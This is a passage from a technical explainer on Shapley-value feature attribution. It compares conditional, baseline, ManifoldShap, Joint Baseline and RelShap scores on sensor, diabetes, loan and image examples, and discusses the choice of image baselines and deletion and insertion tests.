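Frye and colleagues reply that running a model on hybrids is not a controlled study of what it computes. The model was not trained on hybrids, so its outputs for them may be accidents of the training procedure. As shown by the proof in the previous section, real data may determine only the sum of the scores. People can also alter a model to make these scores misleading while barely changing its predictions on real data.

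In support of conditional scores, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions and measured how much accuracy each question added. The Shapley averages of these gains agreed with the original forest's global conditional scores. Theory supports this agreement, because if a model predicts the true probabilities, its average output given some features is the best possible prediction from those features alone. Conditional scores then measure how informative each feature is.

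The objection is stronger for the abalone network than for the outlier detector. The detector flagged hybrids that really were unusual, so many of its outputs were sensible even though the explanations were wrong. The main problem with its scores is that they measure something other than what was asked. The abalone network had no training examples with impossible measurements and no basis for identifying them as impossible, so its scores may not measure anything useful.

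Conditional scores have drawbacks too. In the two-feature simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, the true formula used only the first feature, but conditional Shapley ranked the second higher for more than 30% of the inputs. Frye and colleagues knew the conditional distributions exactly in the outlier experiment, but on real data these distributions have to be estimated, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that errors in the estimates carry over to the scores.

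Both versions remain in use. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software packages use averaged baselines, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast program for tree models, use them by default. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Someone who reads that a study used "SHAP values" may therefore not know what the scores measure.

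*FADO* (2026) points out that neither version shows the causal effect of changing the feature in the world. In the hospital example, the 10-point drop in predicted risk doesn't prove that treatment saves lives, because doctors might give it to patients who were more likely to survive for reasons missing from the records.

### Sensor tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests show that Shapley scores can blame a working sensor even without hybrids. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied two correlated sensors, one of which an attacker might tamper with. Their value function measures how surprising a set of readings is, as the logarithm of 1 divided by its probability density under normal conditions. Each set of sensors has its own density, so there is no need to fill in absent readings. Sensor 1's score is

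φ_1 = ½ v({1}) + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

The bracket measures how surprising sensor 1's reading is, given sensor 2's. If an attacker adds a large amount to sensor 2, a normal reading from sensor 1 becomes surprising because the two no longer match. Blum and colleagues simulated this with a correlation of 0.8 and used a fixed threshold to decide whether sensor 1 was under attack. As the attack on sensor 2 grew, the probability of a false alarm for sensor 1 approached one. Using v({1}), which measures only how unusual sensor 1's own reading is, avoided the problem.

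These explanations could still be right by the ranking standard of the outlier experiment. If sensor 1 stays at its mean, it receives 32% of the growth in surprise and the attacked sensor receives 68%. The attacked sensor therefore ranks first when the attack is large, but sensor 1's score also grows without limit and eventually passes any fixed threshold. Anyone testing explanations has to specify whether people will use the scores to decide what to check first or which sensors are faulty.

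Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, replaced this value function with the best possible classifier for each set of sensors. When the sensors are independent, the full Shapley score and the single-sensor term lead to the same decisions. When two sensors are strongly correlated and the attacker can only add a constant to the first, the Shapley score makes fewer errors than the single-sensor term if the correlation is positive and more if it is negative. Removing hybrids therefore doesn't guarantee that Shapley scores locate a fault better than a much simpler calculation.

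*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) compares SHAP with explanations built into a new outlier detector. The built-in explanations were more accurate on artificial data with known causes and needed far fewer runs of the model. Diop developed the detector, so the comparison isn't independent. It also doesn't separate errors caused by hybrid inputs from those caused by using a limited sample of coalitions, so it doesn't show how much of SHAP's disadvantage comes from hybrids.

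## A diabetes model explained with matching patients instead of hybrids

Conditional Shapley needs no hybrids because it averages the model's outputs over real cases that match the target input. Sundararajan and Najmi wrote this out as a procedure and tried it in 2020 on a small set of medical records. For one ordering of the features, it works like this:

1. Average the model's outputs over all patients in the training data.
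2. Take the first feature and cross out every patient whose value differs from the target's. Average the outputs for those who remain. The change in the average is the first feature's contribution.
3. Cross out more patients in the same way for the next feature, and so on to the last.
4. By then only patients identical to the target remain, so the average equals the model's output for the target.

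A feature's score is its average contribution over all orderings of the features, as in Baseline Shapley. The model runs only on inputs from the records, so its outputs for impossible patients cannot affect the scores.

### Ten features, three of them in use

The records describe 442 people with diabetes. The ten features are age, sex, body mass index (BMI), average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, labelled s1 to s6. The outcome measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso regression to three quarters of the data. The model used only three features, with weights of 399 for BMI, 291 for s5 and 4.9 for blood pressure, and explained 35% of the variance.

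The weights look large because the software library that supplies the data rescales every feature to a standard deviation of about 0.048. For a patient one standard deviation above average on all three features, the model predicts about 33 points more than for an average patient. With the average patient as the baseline, Baseline Shapley gives 19.0 of these points to BMI, 13.8 to s5 and 0.2 to blood pressure. The other seven features are dummies, so they score zero against any baseline.

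When Sundararajan and Najmi compared the two methods on 20 patients, conditional Shapley gave the seven dummy features non-zero scores. Some of these scores may reflect real relations between the features, since a patient's BMI can help predict their blood values. But non-zero scores also arise when too few patients match.

Suppose no other patient shares any of the target's values. Matching on the first feature in an ordering then rules out everyone except the target, so the average jumps to the target's output and that feature gets the whole difference. Each of the ten features comes first in a tenth of the orderings, so they all get the same score. For the patient in the example, each feature would get 3.3 points, and 23 of the 33 points would go to measurements that the model ignores.

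The actual records are less sparse than this, because sex has only two values and many people share an age. But adding a little noise to every feature would make all the values unique. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that all ten features, including sex and BMI, would then get identical scores, although the model's predictions would hardly change.

### Loosening the match

One remedy is to accept patients who are close to the target instead of identical. Sundararajan and Najmi tried two windows, counting a value as a match if it was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the target's. The choice of window changed the scores, including those of s2, which the model doesn't use. They found no clear way to choose the amount of smoothing.

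We can roughly estimate the difficulty by assuming that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that the target is average on all of them. The training data has about 330 patients.

| Features matched | Patients within 0.1 standard deviations | Patients within 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 52 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | fewer than 1 | 1 |

After matching on two or three features, almost no patients remain besides the target, so the later features in the ordering get almost no attribution. More patients would match if the features were correlated, and fewer if the target were unusual. A wider window keeps more patients but makes the match less meaningful. If the window covered the whole range of every feature, all patients would match and every score would be zero.

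### Why a dummy feature can get half the credit

A smaller example from Sundararajan and Najmi has two features and a model that outputs y²:

| Share of cases | x | y | Output y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The target is the rare case, (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, so there are 22.5 points to divide. Only the target has x = 5 or y = 5, so whichever feature comes first gets all 22.5. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 11.25, although x never affects the output.

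This violates the dummy axiom, and other examples violate symmetry and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity fails, for example, for the model 100x + y with three equally common cases, (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output but lowers the score of y from 16.1 to −7.9. The score falls because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so it is a sign of a high output.

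Sundararajan and Najmi also count linearity among the failures, but the discrepancy they find comes from changing the list of features. They explain the model y² with y as the only feature, which gives y a score of 22.5, and the model x with x as the only feature. They then explain the sum of the two models with both features, and y scores 13.25. If both features are used throughout, y scores 11.25 for y² and 2 for x. These add up to 13.25 because averaging over a fixed set of cases is linear in the model.

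### The two sensors again

For the warehouse door with two sensors, matching gives the same scores whichever model predicts the heat loss. The records contain (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, and the target is (1, 1). With no features present, the average output is 0.5. Matching on either sensor leaves only the records with (1, 1), so the average rises to 1. Then matching on the other sensor too changes nothing. Each sensor contributes 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each scores the average, 0.25.

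The calculation uses only the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it gives each sensor a score of 0.25 in the product model, the single-sensor model and the spike model. This avoids the spike model's extreme scores, but it no longer shows that the single-sensor model ignores sensor 2.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley also fits this procedure, given a suitable invented population. In that population, each feature independently takes the target's value with a tiny probability and otherwise takes the baseline's value. Matching on some features then leaves almost only hybrids, which have the target's values on those features and the baseline's values on the rest. Baseline Shapley and conditional Shapley thus differ in the population they assume, and in Baseline Shapley's population, sensors can give conflicting readings.

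### An error about the model or information about the data

Whether sensor 2 should get 0.25 depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a fairness rule that forbids using a certain feature in a model. If the model doesn't use the feature but the feature still gets a large score, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. Yeh and colleagues cite the opposite view from 2018, that such scores are desirable because they can reveal indirect influence.

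Both views are reasonable in the door example. It is wrong to take 0.25 to mean that the single-sensor model uses sensor 2. But the score is accurate about the records, because someone who knows only that sensor 2 reads 1 can correctly infer that the model predicts a heat loss of 1 instead of the average 0.5.

The scores for the noisy diabetes data, by contrast, can't be justified under either reading. Sex gets a tenth of the credit there only because the noise made each recorded value unique, so its score gives no accurate information about the model or about diabetes patients in general.

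Yeh and colleagues give an example with the same defect. A model outputs 10x1 − 10x2, and the data contain a third feature, x3, that the model doesn't use and that is independent of the other two. The target is (3, −3, 10), with an output of 60, while the average output is 0. All features normally stay close to 0, so a value of 10 is very rare. When a program estimates the distribution by spreading a little probability around each recorded case, nearly all the cases it finds near x3 = 10 are copies of the target. Matching on x3 alone therefore gives almost 60, while matching on x1 or x2 alone gives about 30. As a result, x3 scores 30, and x1 and x2 score 15 each. The correct scores are 0 for x3 and 30 each for x1 and x2.

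More data can expose this kind of error. In a 2022 simulation of the example, one method of sampling from the estimated distribution still gave x3 too much credit with about 1,000 cases, but gave it almost no credit with more than 10,000. Real dependence, such as the agreement between the door sensors, would not fade as the number of records grew.

Another common method trains a second model to predict the first model's output from whichever features are present. Its scores for x3 were still too high with 100,000 cases. Yeh and colleagues prove that the second model that best fits the training data reproduces the averages from exact matching, which can explain the high scores. A flexible enough second model therefore has the same sparsity problem, although restrictions that keep the model from fitting every case can reduce the problem.

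### Keeping only the plausible hybrids

In 2023, Taufiq and colleagues proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. It constructs hybrids as averaged-baseline Shapley does, but discards the implausible ones before averaging. In its simplest version, which ignores causal relations between the features, the steps are:

1. Choose a region Z of plausible inputs. It can be the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data, or a classifier can learn to distinguish real cases from altered copies.
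2. For each coalition, fill in the absent features from many data cases.
3. Keep only the hybrids inside Z and average the model's outputs for them.

In symbols, with X drawn from the data,

v(S) = E[ f(x_S; X_rest), given that (x_S; X_rest) is in Z ]

If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ, however much the models differ outside Z. Among methods that fill in absent features at random and have this guarantee, ManifoldShap draws them from a distribution as close as possible to the one averaged-baseline Shapley uses.

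If Z covers every possible input, the scores are the averaged-baseline scores. A smaller Z protects the scores from more of the model's unreliable outputs, but it also removes combinations that would show which features the model uses, so the dummy axiom can fail. In the simulation by Taufiq and colleagues with two correlated features, ManifoldShap ranked the second feature above the first for 4% of the inputs, even though the true formula ignores the second. Conditional Shapley made this error far more often. With the altered formula, ManifoldShap's share rose to about 10%, still far below that of the averaged-baseline variant.

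Another test used tampered classifiers on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and on a dataset about crime in US communities. Inside the plausible region, the classifiers used only race for the defendants and only the share of white residents for the communities. Outside it, they used only two invented columns correlated with race. Averaged-baseline and conditional scores both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 cases in each dataset and never ranked an invented column first. The test suited ManifoldShap because the tampering began exactly at the edge of the region ManifoldShap used. An attacker who drew the boundary differently might hide the use of race better.

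### Weighting each hybrid by its density

Yeh and colleagues had proposed another compromise in 2022, which keeps a single baseline. It multiplies the model's output for each hybrid by the probability density p of that hybrid:

v(S) = f(x_S; x′_rest) × p(x_S; x′_rest)

Yeh and colleagues call this method Joint Baseline Shapley. It applies Baseline Shapley to the product of the model and the density. For the spike model, the density at (1, 0) is zero, so the output of 10 there has no effect.

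Joint Baseline Shapley was designed to protect against tampering more fully than conditional Shapley does. Someone can tamper with conditional scores too, by changing the model where data are rare. When the calculation matches on a rare value, it averages over only the few cases that share it, so those cases determine the result even if they are a tiny part of the data. Joint Baseline Shapley doesn't divide by the probability of the matched values, so rare cases keep their small weight.

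The method requires an estimate of the density p for every hybrid, so Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real cases from hybrids. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being real, p is proportional to c/(1 − c). This is easier than estimating a separate conditional distribution for every coalition.

In their 2022 test, they trained a neural network on census records, which they had biased by sex, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then retrained it so that sex had the opposite effect on inputs outside the data, while at least 99% of its predictions on test cases stayed the same. The average Baseline Shapley score for sex turned negative, the conditional scores fell by more than half, and the Joint Baseline score fell only slightly.

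Yeh and colleagues prove that their value function is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, but these axioms apply to the model and the density together. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if it affects neither. The scores add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) instead of the difference between the two predictions, f(x) − f(x′). Even a model that outputs 1 for every input gets non-zero scores if the target is rarer than the baseline.

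Taufiq and colleagues show how misleading Shapley scores can be when they are computed from the model's output multiplied by the data density. Suppose two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model outputs e^(x1²/2), which ignores x2. The density is proportional to e^(−x1²/2) × e^(−x2²/2), so x1 cancels out of the product. From the baseline (0, 0) to the target (2, 1), the model's output rises from 1 to 7.39, but x1 scores zero and x2 gets the only non-zero score.

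The table compares the methods on the door example. It gives the scores of sensors 1 and 2 for the single-sensor model in two cases. In the first, the sensors always agree. In the second, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 40% of the records, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 10%. The region for ManifoldShap contains every combination that occurs in the records.

| Method | Sensors always agree | Sensors disagree in 20% of records | Sum of the scores |
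|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | f(x) − f(x′) |
| Averaged-baseline Shapley | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | f(x) − average output |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.35 and 0.15 | f(x) − average output |
| ManifoldShap | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 | f(x) − average output in Z |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.15 | f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) |

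Every method that avoids the impossible hybrids gives sensor 2 an attribution of 0.25 when the sensors always agree, even though the model doesn't use it. ManifoldShap can detect that the model ignores sensor 2 if the sensors sometimes disagree, because it can then use the combinations in which their readings differ.

### Estimating conditional scores in 2026

Regression can also estimate these averages, and it doesn't need exact matches because it uses patients with similar values. The average output among patients with a given BMI and sex is the best prediction of the model's output from BMI and sex alone, so a program can fit a separate regression for each coalition, or 1,022 regressions for ten features.

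*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests this approach with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN can make predictions from a new table without further training, which saves time when there are hundreds of coalitions. In a simulation with eight normally distributed features, it was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were even more accurate, but they got notably worse when the data followed a different distribution.

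True conditional scores are unknown for real data, so the paper compares the estimates with the model's predictions instead. It takes the squared difference between the prediction for a case and the estimated value of each coalition, then averages over cases and coalitions. A lower average is better, but even perfect estimates don't reach zero, because the features in a coalition rarely determine the prediction on their own.

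One of its five datasets again has 442 diabetes patients and ten features, with 332 patients for training and 110 to explain. The model being explained was a form of linear regression. TabPFN's error was 0.125 to 0.126, compared with 0.196 from treating the features as independent. But ordinary linear regressions, one for each coalition, also reached 0.126 and took about two seconds, while TabPFN took at least four minutes.

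The results depended strongly on the model being explained. On the abalone data with all eight features, TabPFN had an error 3.3% lower than the previous best method and took about four minutes instead of 12 hours, although on different hardware. On a wine dataset with a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, TabPFN's error was between 0.129 and 0.145. Random forest regressions reached 0.071, and ignoring the dependence between features gave 0.145. Most versions of TabPFN therefore did hardly better than assuming independence, although the paper describes TabPFN as slightly worse on such models.

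*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides confidence intervals for a global score, which measures how much each feature helps to predict the model's output across all cases. These intervals don't apply to a single patient's scores. In simulations with 500 cases and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those two features contained the true value in only 73% and 68% of runs, and more data didn't help. For such features, the paper recommends a joint score or a different estimate of the error.

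The same paper tests a model, 2x1 + x3, that doesn't use the feature x2, although x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. All features have a variance of 1, so 2x1 has a variance of 4. x2 explains 64% of that variance, or 2.56, but only when x1 isn't already known, which is the case in half the orderings. The conditional global score of x2 is therefore 1.28. The intervals for this score excluded zero in all 60 runs, while the averaged-baseline intervals did so in only 5%. A statistically significant conditional score is therefore not evidence that the model uses a feature.

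### Using database rules instead of estimates

Some impossible combinations break a known rule, so no one has to estimate how likely they are. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses rules from the database that the records came from. In its loan example, each age belongs to one life stage: young, middle or older. Combining the age of a 35-year-old applicant with the other values of a 63-year-old produces someone who is 35 and "older". RelShap changes the life stage to "middle" whenever it keeps the age of 35, and otherwise fills in absent features as usual.

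Lee and colleagues tested the method with a model that outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. They added a term that depends on life stage but takes effect only when age and life stage contradict each other. Such contradictions appeared in 31.8% of coalitions for Kernel SHAP with its usual averaged baselines, 5.1% for ManifoldShap, 4.8% for conditional Shapley and none for RelShap. Only RelShap always gave age the larger score, however strong the added term was.

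RelShap's advantage over conditional Shapley in this comparison comes more from how the conditional scores were estimated than from how they are defined. With these two features and this rule, both methods have the same value function, because age determines life stage and life stage restricts age to the range for that stage. Exact conditional scores would therefore have been just as good as RelShap's, and would also break the dummy axiom. Suppose half of all applicants are over 50, as are 40% of those in the middle life stage. For a 35-year-old in that stage, age scores −0.45 and life stage −0.05, although the model ignores life stage for every real applicant.

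Across nine datasets, Lee and colleagues found that 64% to 93% of coalitions broke at least one rule, depending on the sampling method and how many kinds of rules they counted. RelShap often changed the feature ranking, but nobody knows the correct ranking for most of these datasets.

RelShap can also run into the sparsity problem. It can search the data for rules, and in a small table some rules hold only by accident. If every patient had a unique s5 value, each value would occur with only one age, sex and BMI, so the search would find that s5 determines all three. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the rules before applying them, and warn that false rules would distort the scores. An optional mode traces values back to individual records. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so keeping the age also fixes this person's employment and total payments. If every feature identified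 the applicant this way, they would all get the same score, as in the noisy diabetes data.

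## Photographs with blacked-out pixels

Photographs have no simple rule like the one that ties age to life stage, but most of their hybrids are visibly unnatural. A program stores a picture as numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, with 0 as the darkest value. A common baseline for explaining an image classifier is a picture of all zeros, which is black. (If the program first subtracts the average colour, zero stands for that colour instead.) In a hybrid, the pixels in the coalition keep their colours and all the others are black. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the hybrids range from a few coloured dots on black to a photograph with a few black dots. Halfway through a random ordering, half of the pixels are black, scattered across the picture.

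Many programs switch square patches instead of single pixels to save time. Each hybrid then looks like a photograph with black tiles on it. Even a coarse grid of 7 × 7 patches has about 560 trillion coalitions, so these programs still have to sample them.

### Two separate faults of black

With a black baseline, black pixels score zero because replacing them with the baseline doesn't change them, and very dark pixels usually score close to zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) demonstrated this on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network correctly recognised a killer whale, but the scores did not highlight the black parts of the animal. The paper tested Integrated Gradients, but pixels that match the baseline also score zero under Baseline Shapley.

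A hypothetical model shows how much evidence can disappear. It recognises the whale by contrast, subtracting the brightness of the animal's back from that of the white patch behind its eye. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. In the target, the patch is 1 and the back is 0, so the output is 1.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score of the white patch | Score of the black back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black everywhere | 0 | 1 | 0 |
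| White everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey everywhere | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The most distant value for each pixel | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The model uses the white patch and the black back equally, but the black baseline credits only the patch, and the white baseline credits only the back. A grey baseline works here because nothing in the target is grey, but it would fail for a grey animal such as an elephant.

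Mixing black tiles with the original pixels creates a second problem. The tiles have sharp edges, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may respond to those edges as if they belonged to the scene. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example of a bird whose forehead, eyes and beak are all blacked out. Together the three black regions may form a line, a new shape that can affect the output whatever the bird's colour. White tiles would make the whale's back show up in the scores, but they look no more natural than black ones.

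### What to put in place of black

Each of the usual replacements removes some information and leaves or adds something else:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred version of the picture | Edges and fine texture | Leaves rough shapes and large areas of colour |
| Random noise | Colour and detail | Adds speckle, and some noise pixels match the original by chance |
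| Mean colour of the data | Colour and detail | Adds flat dots or tiles with new edges, and is blind to that colour |
| Most distant colour | The original colour of every pixel | Leaves the outlines, as in a harsh photographic negative |
| Pixels from other photographs | The original content | Adds fragments of other scenes |
| Infill from an image generator | Whatever the visible part doesn't suggest | Leaves what the generator can guess, and may add new evidence |

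Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives to the black baseline in 2020: the most distant colour, blur, and two kinds of noise. Replacing each pixel with the colour most distant from its own changes every pixel, so black pixels no longer automatically score zero. But the resulting picture still contains much of the original, so it doesn't represent missing information. In the whale example, the model's output for this picture is −1 instead of 0, so the scores have to sum to 2.

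Blur looks more like missing information to a person, but it favours fine detail. Blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so a smooth region can score little even if the network relies on it. Noise doesn't have this bias, but some of its pixels match the photograph by chance. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest removing the effect of these matches by averaging the scores over many noise pictures. For Baseline Shapley, averaging would fix only the blindness to matching pixels, because every run would still use a photograph sprinkled with noise.

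Generated infill is the only replacement in the table designed to make the mixture look natural, but it can put back the evidence that was masked. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, consider a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves only by the snow in the background. If a program masks the snow, the generator fills the gap around the husky with more snow, so the output stays the same, as if the snow didn't matter. If the program masks the dog instead, the generator may cover it with snow too, which strengthens the evidence.

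Shapley scores based on infill could therefore credit the dog, because the generator is more likely to fill in snow when the dog is visible. For the same reason, conditional Shapley credits features the model doesn't use. An engineer looking for this defect in the classifier would be better off using a grey tile, even though it looks unnatural.

### Tests that delete and insert pixels

Researchers often compare attribution methods by checking what happens to the output when they replace the highest-scoring pixels. The deletion test works like this:

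1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the top pixel with its baseline value and run the model. Then replace the next pixel as well, and so on until only the baseline remains.
3. Add up the outputs. A low total counts as good, because the output fell quickly.

The insertion test starts with the baseline and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high total is good. Every picture in either test is a hybrid, except the first and last. The tests therefore depend on a baseline, just as the explanations do.

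The effect appears even in a linear model, such as one whose output is 4 times the brightness of pixel A plus the brightness of pixel B. In the target, A is 0.5 and B is 1, so the output is 3.

| Replacement | Total if A goes first | Total if B goes first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | A, then B |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | B, then A |

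If a model is linear, replacing a pixel with its baseline value lowers the output by exactly the pixel's Baseline Shapley score. Each drop carries through every later step of the deletion test, so the best order runs from the highest score to the lowest. Baseline Shapley therefore always achieves the best possible result on the test when both use the same baseline, whatever that baseline is.

Picard and colleagues prove that, with a zero baseline, the best methods are those that rank pixels by weight times value. On a linear model, these include Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blanks one region at a time. They also analyse a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, and find that the best methods are instead Saliency, which ranks pixels by the gradient alone, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

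The order in this second result is backwards. The noise brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average, which raises the output if the pixel's weight is positive. Starting with the smallest weight therefore gives the lowest total. In the example, starting with B gives 3.5 + 5.5 = 9, while Saliency's order gives 5 + 5.5 = 10.5. The main point still holds, because the best order changes from A first with black to B first with noise.

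Picard and colleagues then ran the tests on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. (Their paper is dated June 2024 but came out in December 2025.) They tried 11 baselines: two kinds of noise, several single colours, shuffled pixels, and pictures with scrambled frequencies. In the deletion test, they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline. Someone who wanted a particular method to rank highly could look for a baseline that favoured it.

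Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings, but because of a flaw in the test. The insertion test starts with a picture made up entirely of baseline values, and on average 80% of its score came from pictures unlike the network's training data. According to Picard and colleagues, the test therefore rewards methods that make the picture resemble the training data in few steps. Most of the deletion score came from pictures closer to the training data. On a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a series of patches, deletion rankings were as unstable as on ResNet50, and insertion rankings were less stable.

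In 2024, other researchers proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to solve this problem. The combined score looked stable in their tests, but Picard and colleagues tried a wider range of baselines and found that it also depended on the baseline. They suspect that the earlier tests lacked baselines that remove a lot of information.

### A separate baseline for each network

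Picard and colleagues judge a baseline by two criteria. It should remove information, which they measure by how far the network's raw class scores fall as the baseline covers more of the picture. It should also keep the pictures close to the training data, which they measure by the distance to the nearest training picture in the network's internal representations rather than in pixels.

None of the existing baselines tested met both criteria. The more information a baseline removed, the further it pushed the pictures from the training data. For most of the baselines, the network still confidently assigned a class to a picture filled entirely with the baseline. A black or grey rectangle that looks blank to a person can therefore still act as evidence for a class.

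The proposed baseline is a picture designed so that the last layer of the network receives only zeros. A program finds it by keeping the average strength of each frequency in the training pictures and adjusting only how the frequencies line up, until the network's internal response is as close to zero as possible. The class scores then come almost entirely from constants built into the last layer. Because this baseline does not depend on the picture being explained, it cannot repaint the snow in the husky picture.

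Picard and colleagues report a better balance between the two criteria on ResNet50, but they show the improvement only in a chart, without values. Part of the result follows from the design, because a picture chosen to produce no internal response will remove information when it covers the whole photograph. But a small piece of it next to a husky's ear could still produce a response. They acknowledge that the search may fail to find the best picture.

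The baselines for nine networks looked very different from each other, which makes it hard to compare explanations across networks. If each network has its own baseline, two sets of scores for the same photograph measure contributions relative to different reference points, even if the networks make the same prediction.

### Learning the values that stand for absence

Ren and colleagues also fit the baseline to the network, but they judge it by how simple an explanation it produces. They break the output into the effects of combinations of features. In the rent example from the first section, the changes have effects of 300 for area alone, 500 for location alone and 300 for the two jointly. In general, the effect that belongs to a set S as a whole is

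U_S = Σ over all T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Game theorists call this the Harsanyi dividend, and Ren and colleagues call a set with a sizeable effect a causal pattern. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the features in its set, as it did with the joint 300 in the rent example.

If a network recognises a bird's head only when the forehead, eyes and beak are all present, replacing any one of them with an empty value should remove the whole effect. Blurring the forehead might leave part of it. The calculation would then count that part as a separate pattern of eyes and beak, which the network does not have.

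Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two features, w(x1 − 2)(x2 − 3). Take w = 1 and the target (3, 4), for which the output is 1:

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Effect of x1 alone | Effect of x2 alone | Joint effect | Scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −4 | −3 | 6 | −1 and 0 |

They call the baseline (1, 1) incorrect because it turns one pattern into several. For functions of this form, m wrong baseline values can produce up to 2^m patterns. But the scores −1 and 0 are a valid answer to why the output is 1 instead of 2. The baseline (2, 3) gives the simplest description of the function, which is a good reason to prefer it when no particular comparison matters.

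Nobody knows the right values for a real network in advance, so Ren and colleagues learn them. They look for values that remove as much of the existing effects as possible without creating new ones. This makes sense because a network's behaviour on masked pictures is usually simple enough. Fewer than 100 patterns can approximate its outputs for all 2^n hybrids of a picture. The method requires a lot of computation.

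In 2021, they measured how much effect remained or newly appeared after masking, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Lower numbers are better:

| Way of masking | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Sampling from a conditional distribution | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned values did best on both, as expected, because Ren and colleagues chose them to keep leftover and new effects small. The patterns also depend on how the program masks features, and there is no independent record of what the network uses to check them against. The other rows are more informative. Zero was the worst choice for the digits, even though they appear on a black background, and the mean was the worst for the photographs. How natural a baseline looks to people is therefore a poor guide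 to how a network will respond to it.

### Black patches for an object detector

A black image is still a practical baseline. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, applied Baseline Shapley to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and name its class. They preferred it to SHAP's averages because its scores don't depend on a dataset's distribution. They used a black image as the baseline, taking it to mean "no information".

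A detector can find several objects in a picture, so the method must first reduce its output to one number. Suppose we want to explain why the detector found a particular car. The program runs the detector on a partly blacked-out copy of the picture and compares each detected object with the original car. For each object, it multiplies the overlap of the two boxes by a measure of how well the classes agree, and the highest product is the picture's score. If one object has an overlap of 0.8 and a class agreement of 0.9, and another car nearby has an overlap of 0.1 and full agreement, the products are 0.72 and 0.1, so the score is 0.72.

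Kuroki and Yamasaki estimate the Shapley values from random masks at several levels of coverage. With three levels, the masks leave a quarter, half and three quarters of the patches visible. At each level, the program takes the average score of the pictures in which a patch is visible and subtracts the average score of those in which it is black. It then averages the differences over the levels and divides each patch's result equally among its pixels.

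The black baseline makes more sense for a detector than for a classifier, which has to divide its confidence among its classes even when the picture is empty. A detector can return no detections. If it returns none for the black image, the similarity score is 0, which is a natural starting point for explaining a detection.

Using patches also reduces the problem that black pixels get no credit. A black pixel on the edge of a tyre shares the credit of its patch if the patch also contains brighter pixels. But if a patch lies wholly inside a black tyre, masking it changes nothing and its score should be close to zero, however much the detector relies on tyres. The pictures are still unlike ordinary photographs when partly blacked out, and testing the detector on an all-black image reveals little about how it handles these partly black pictures.

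### Where zero is physically impossible

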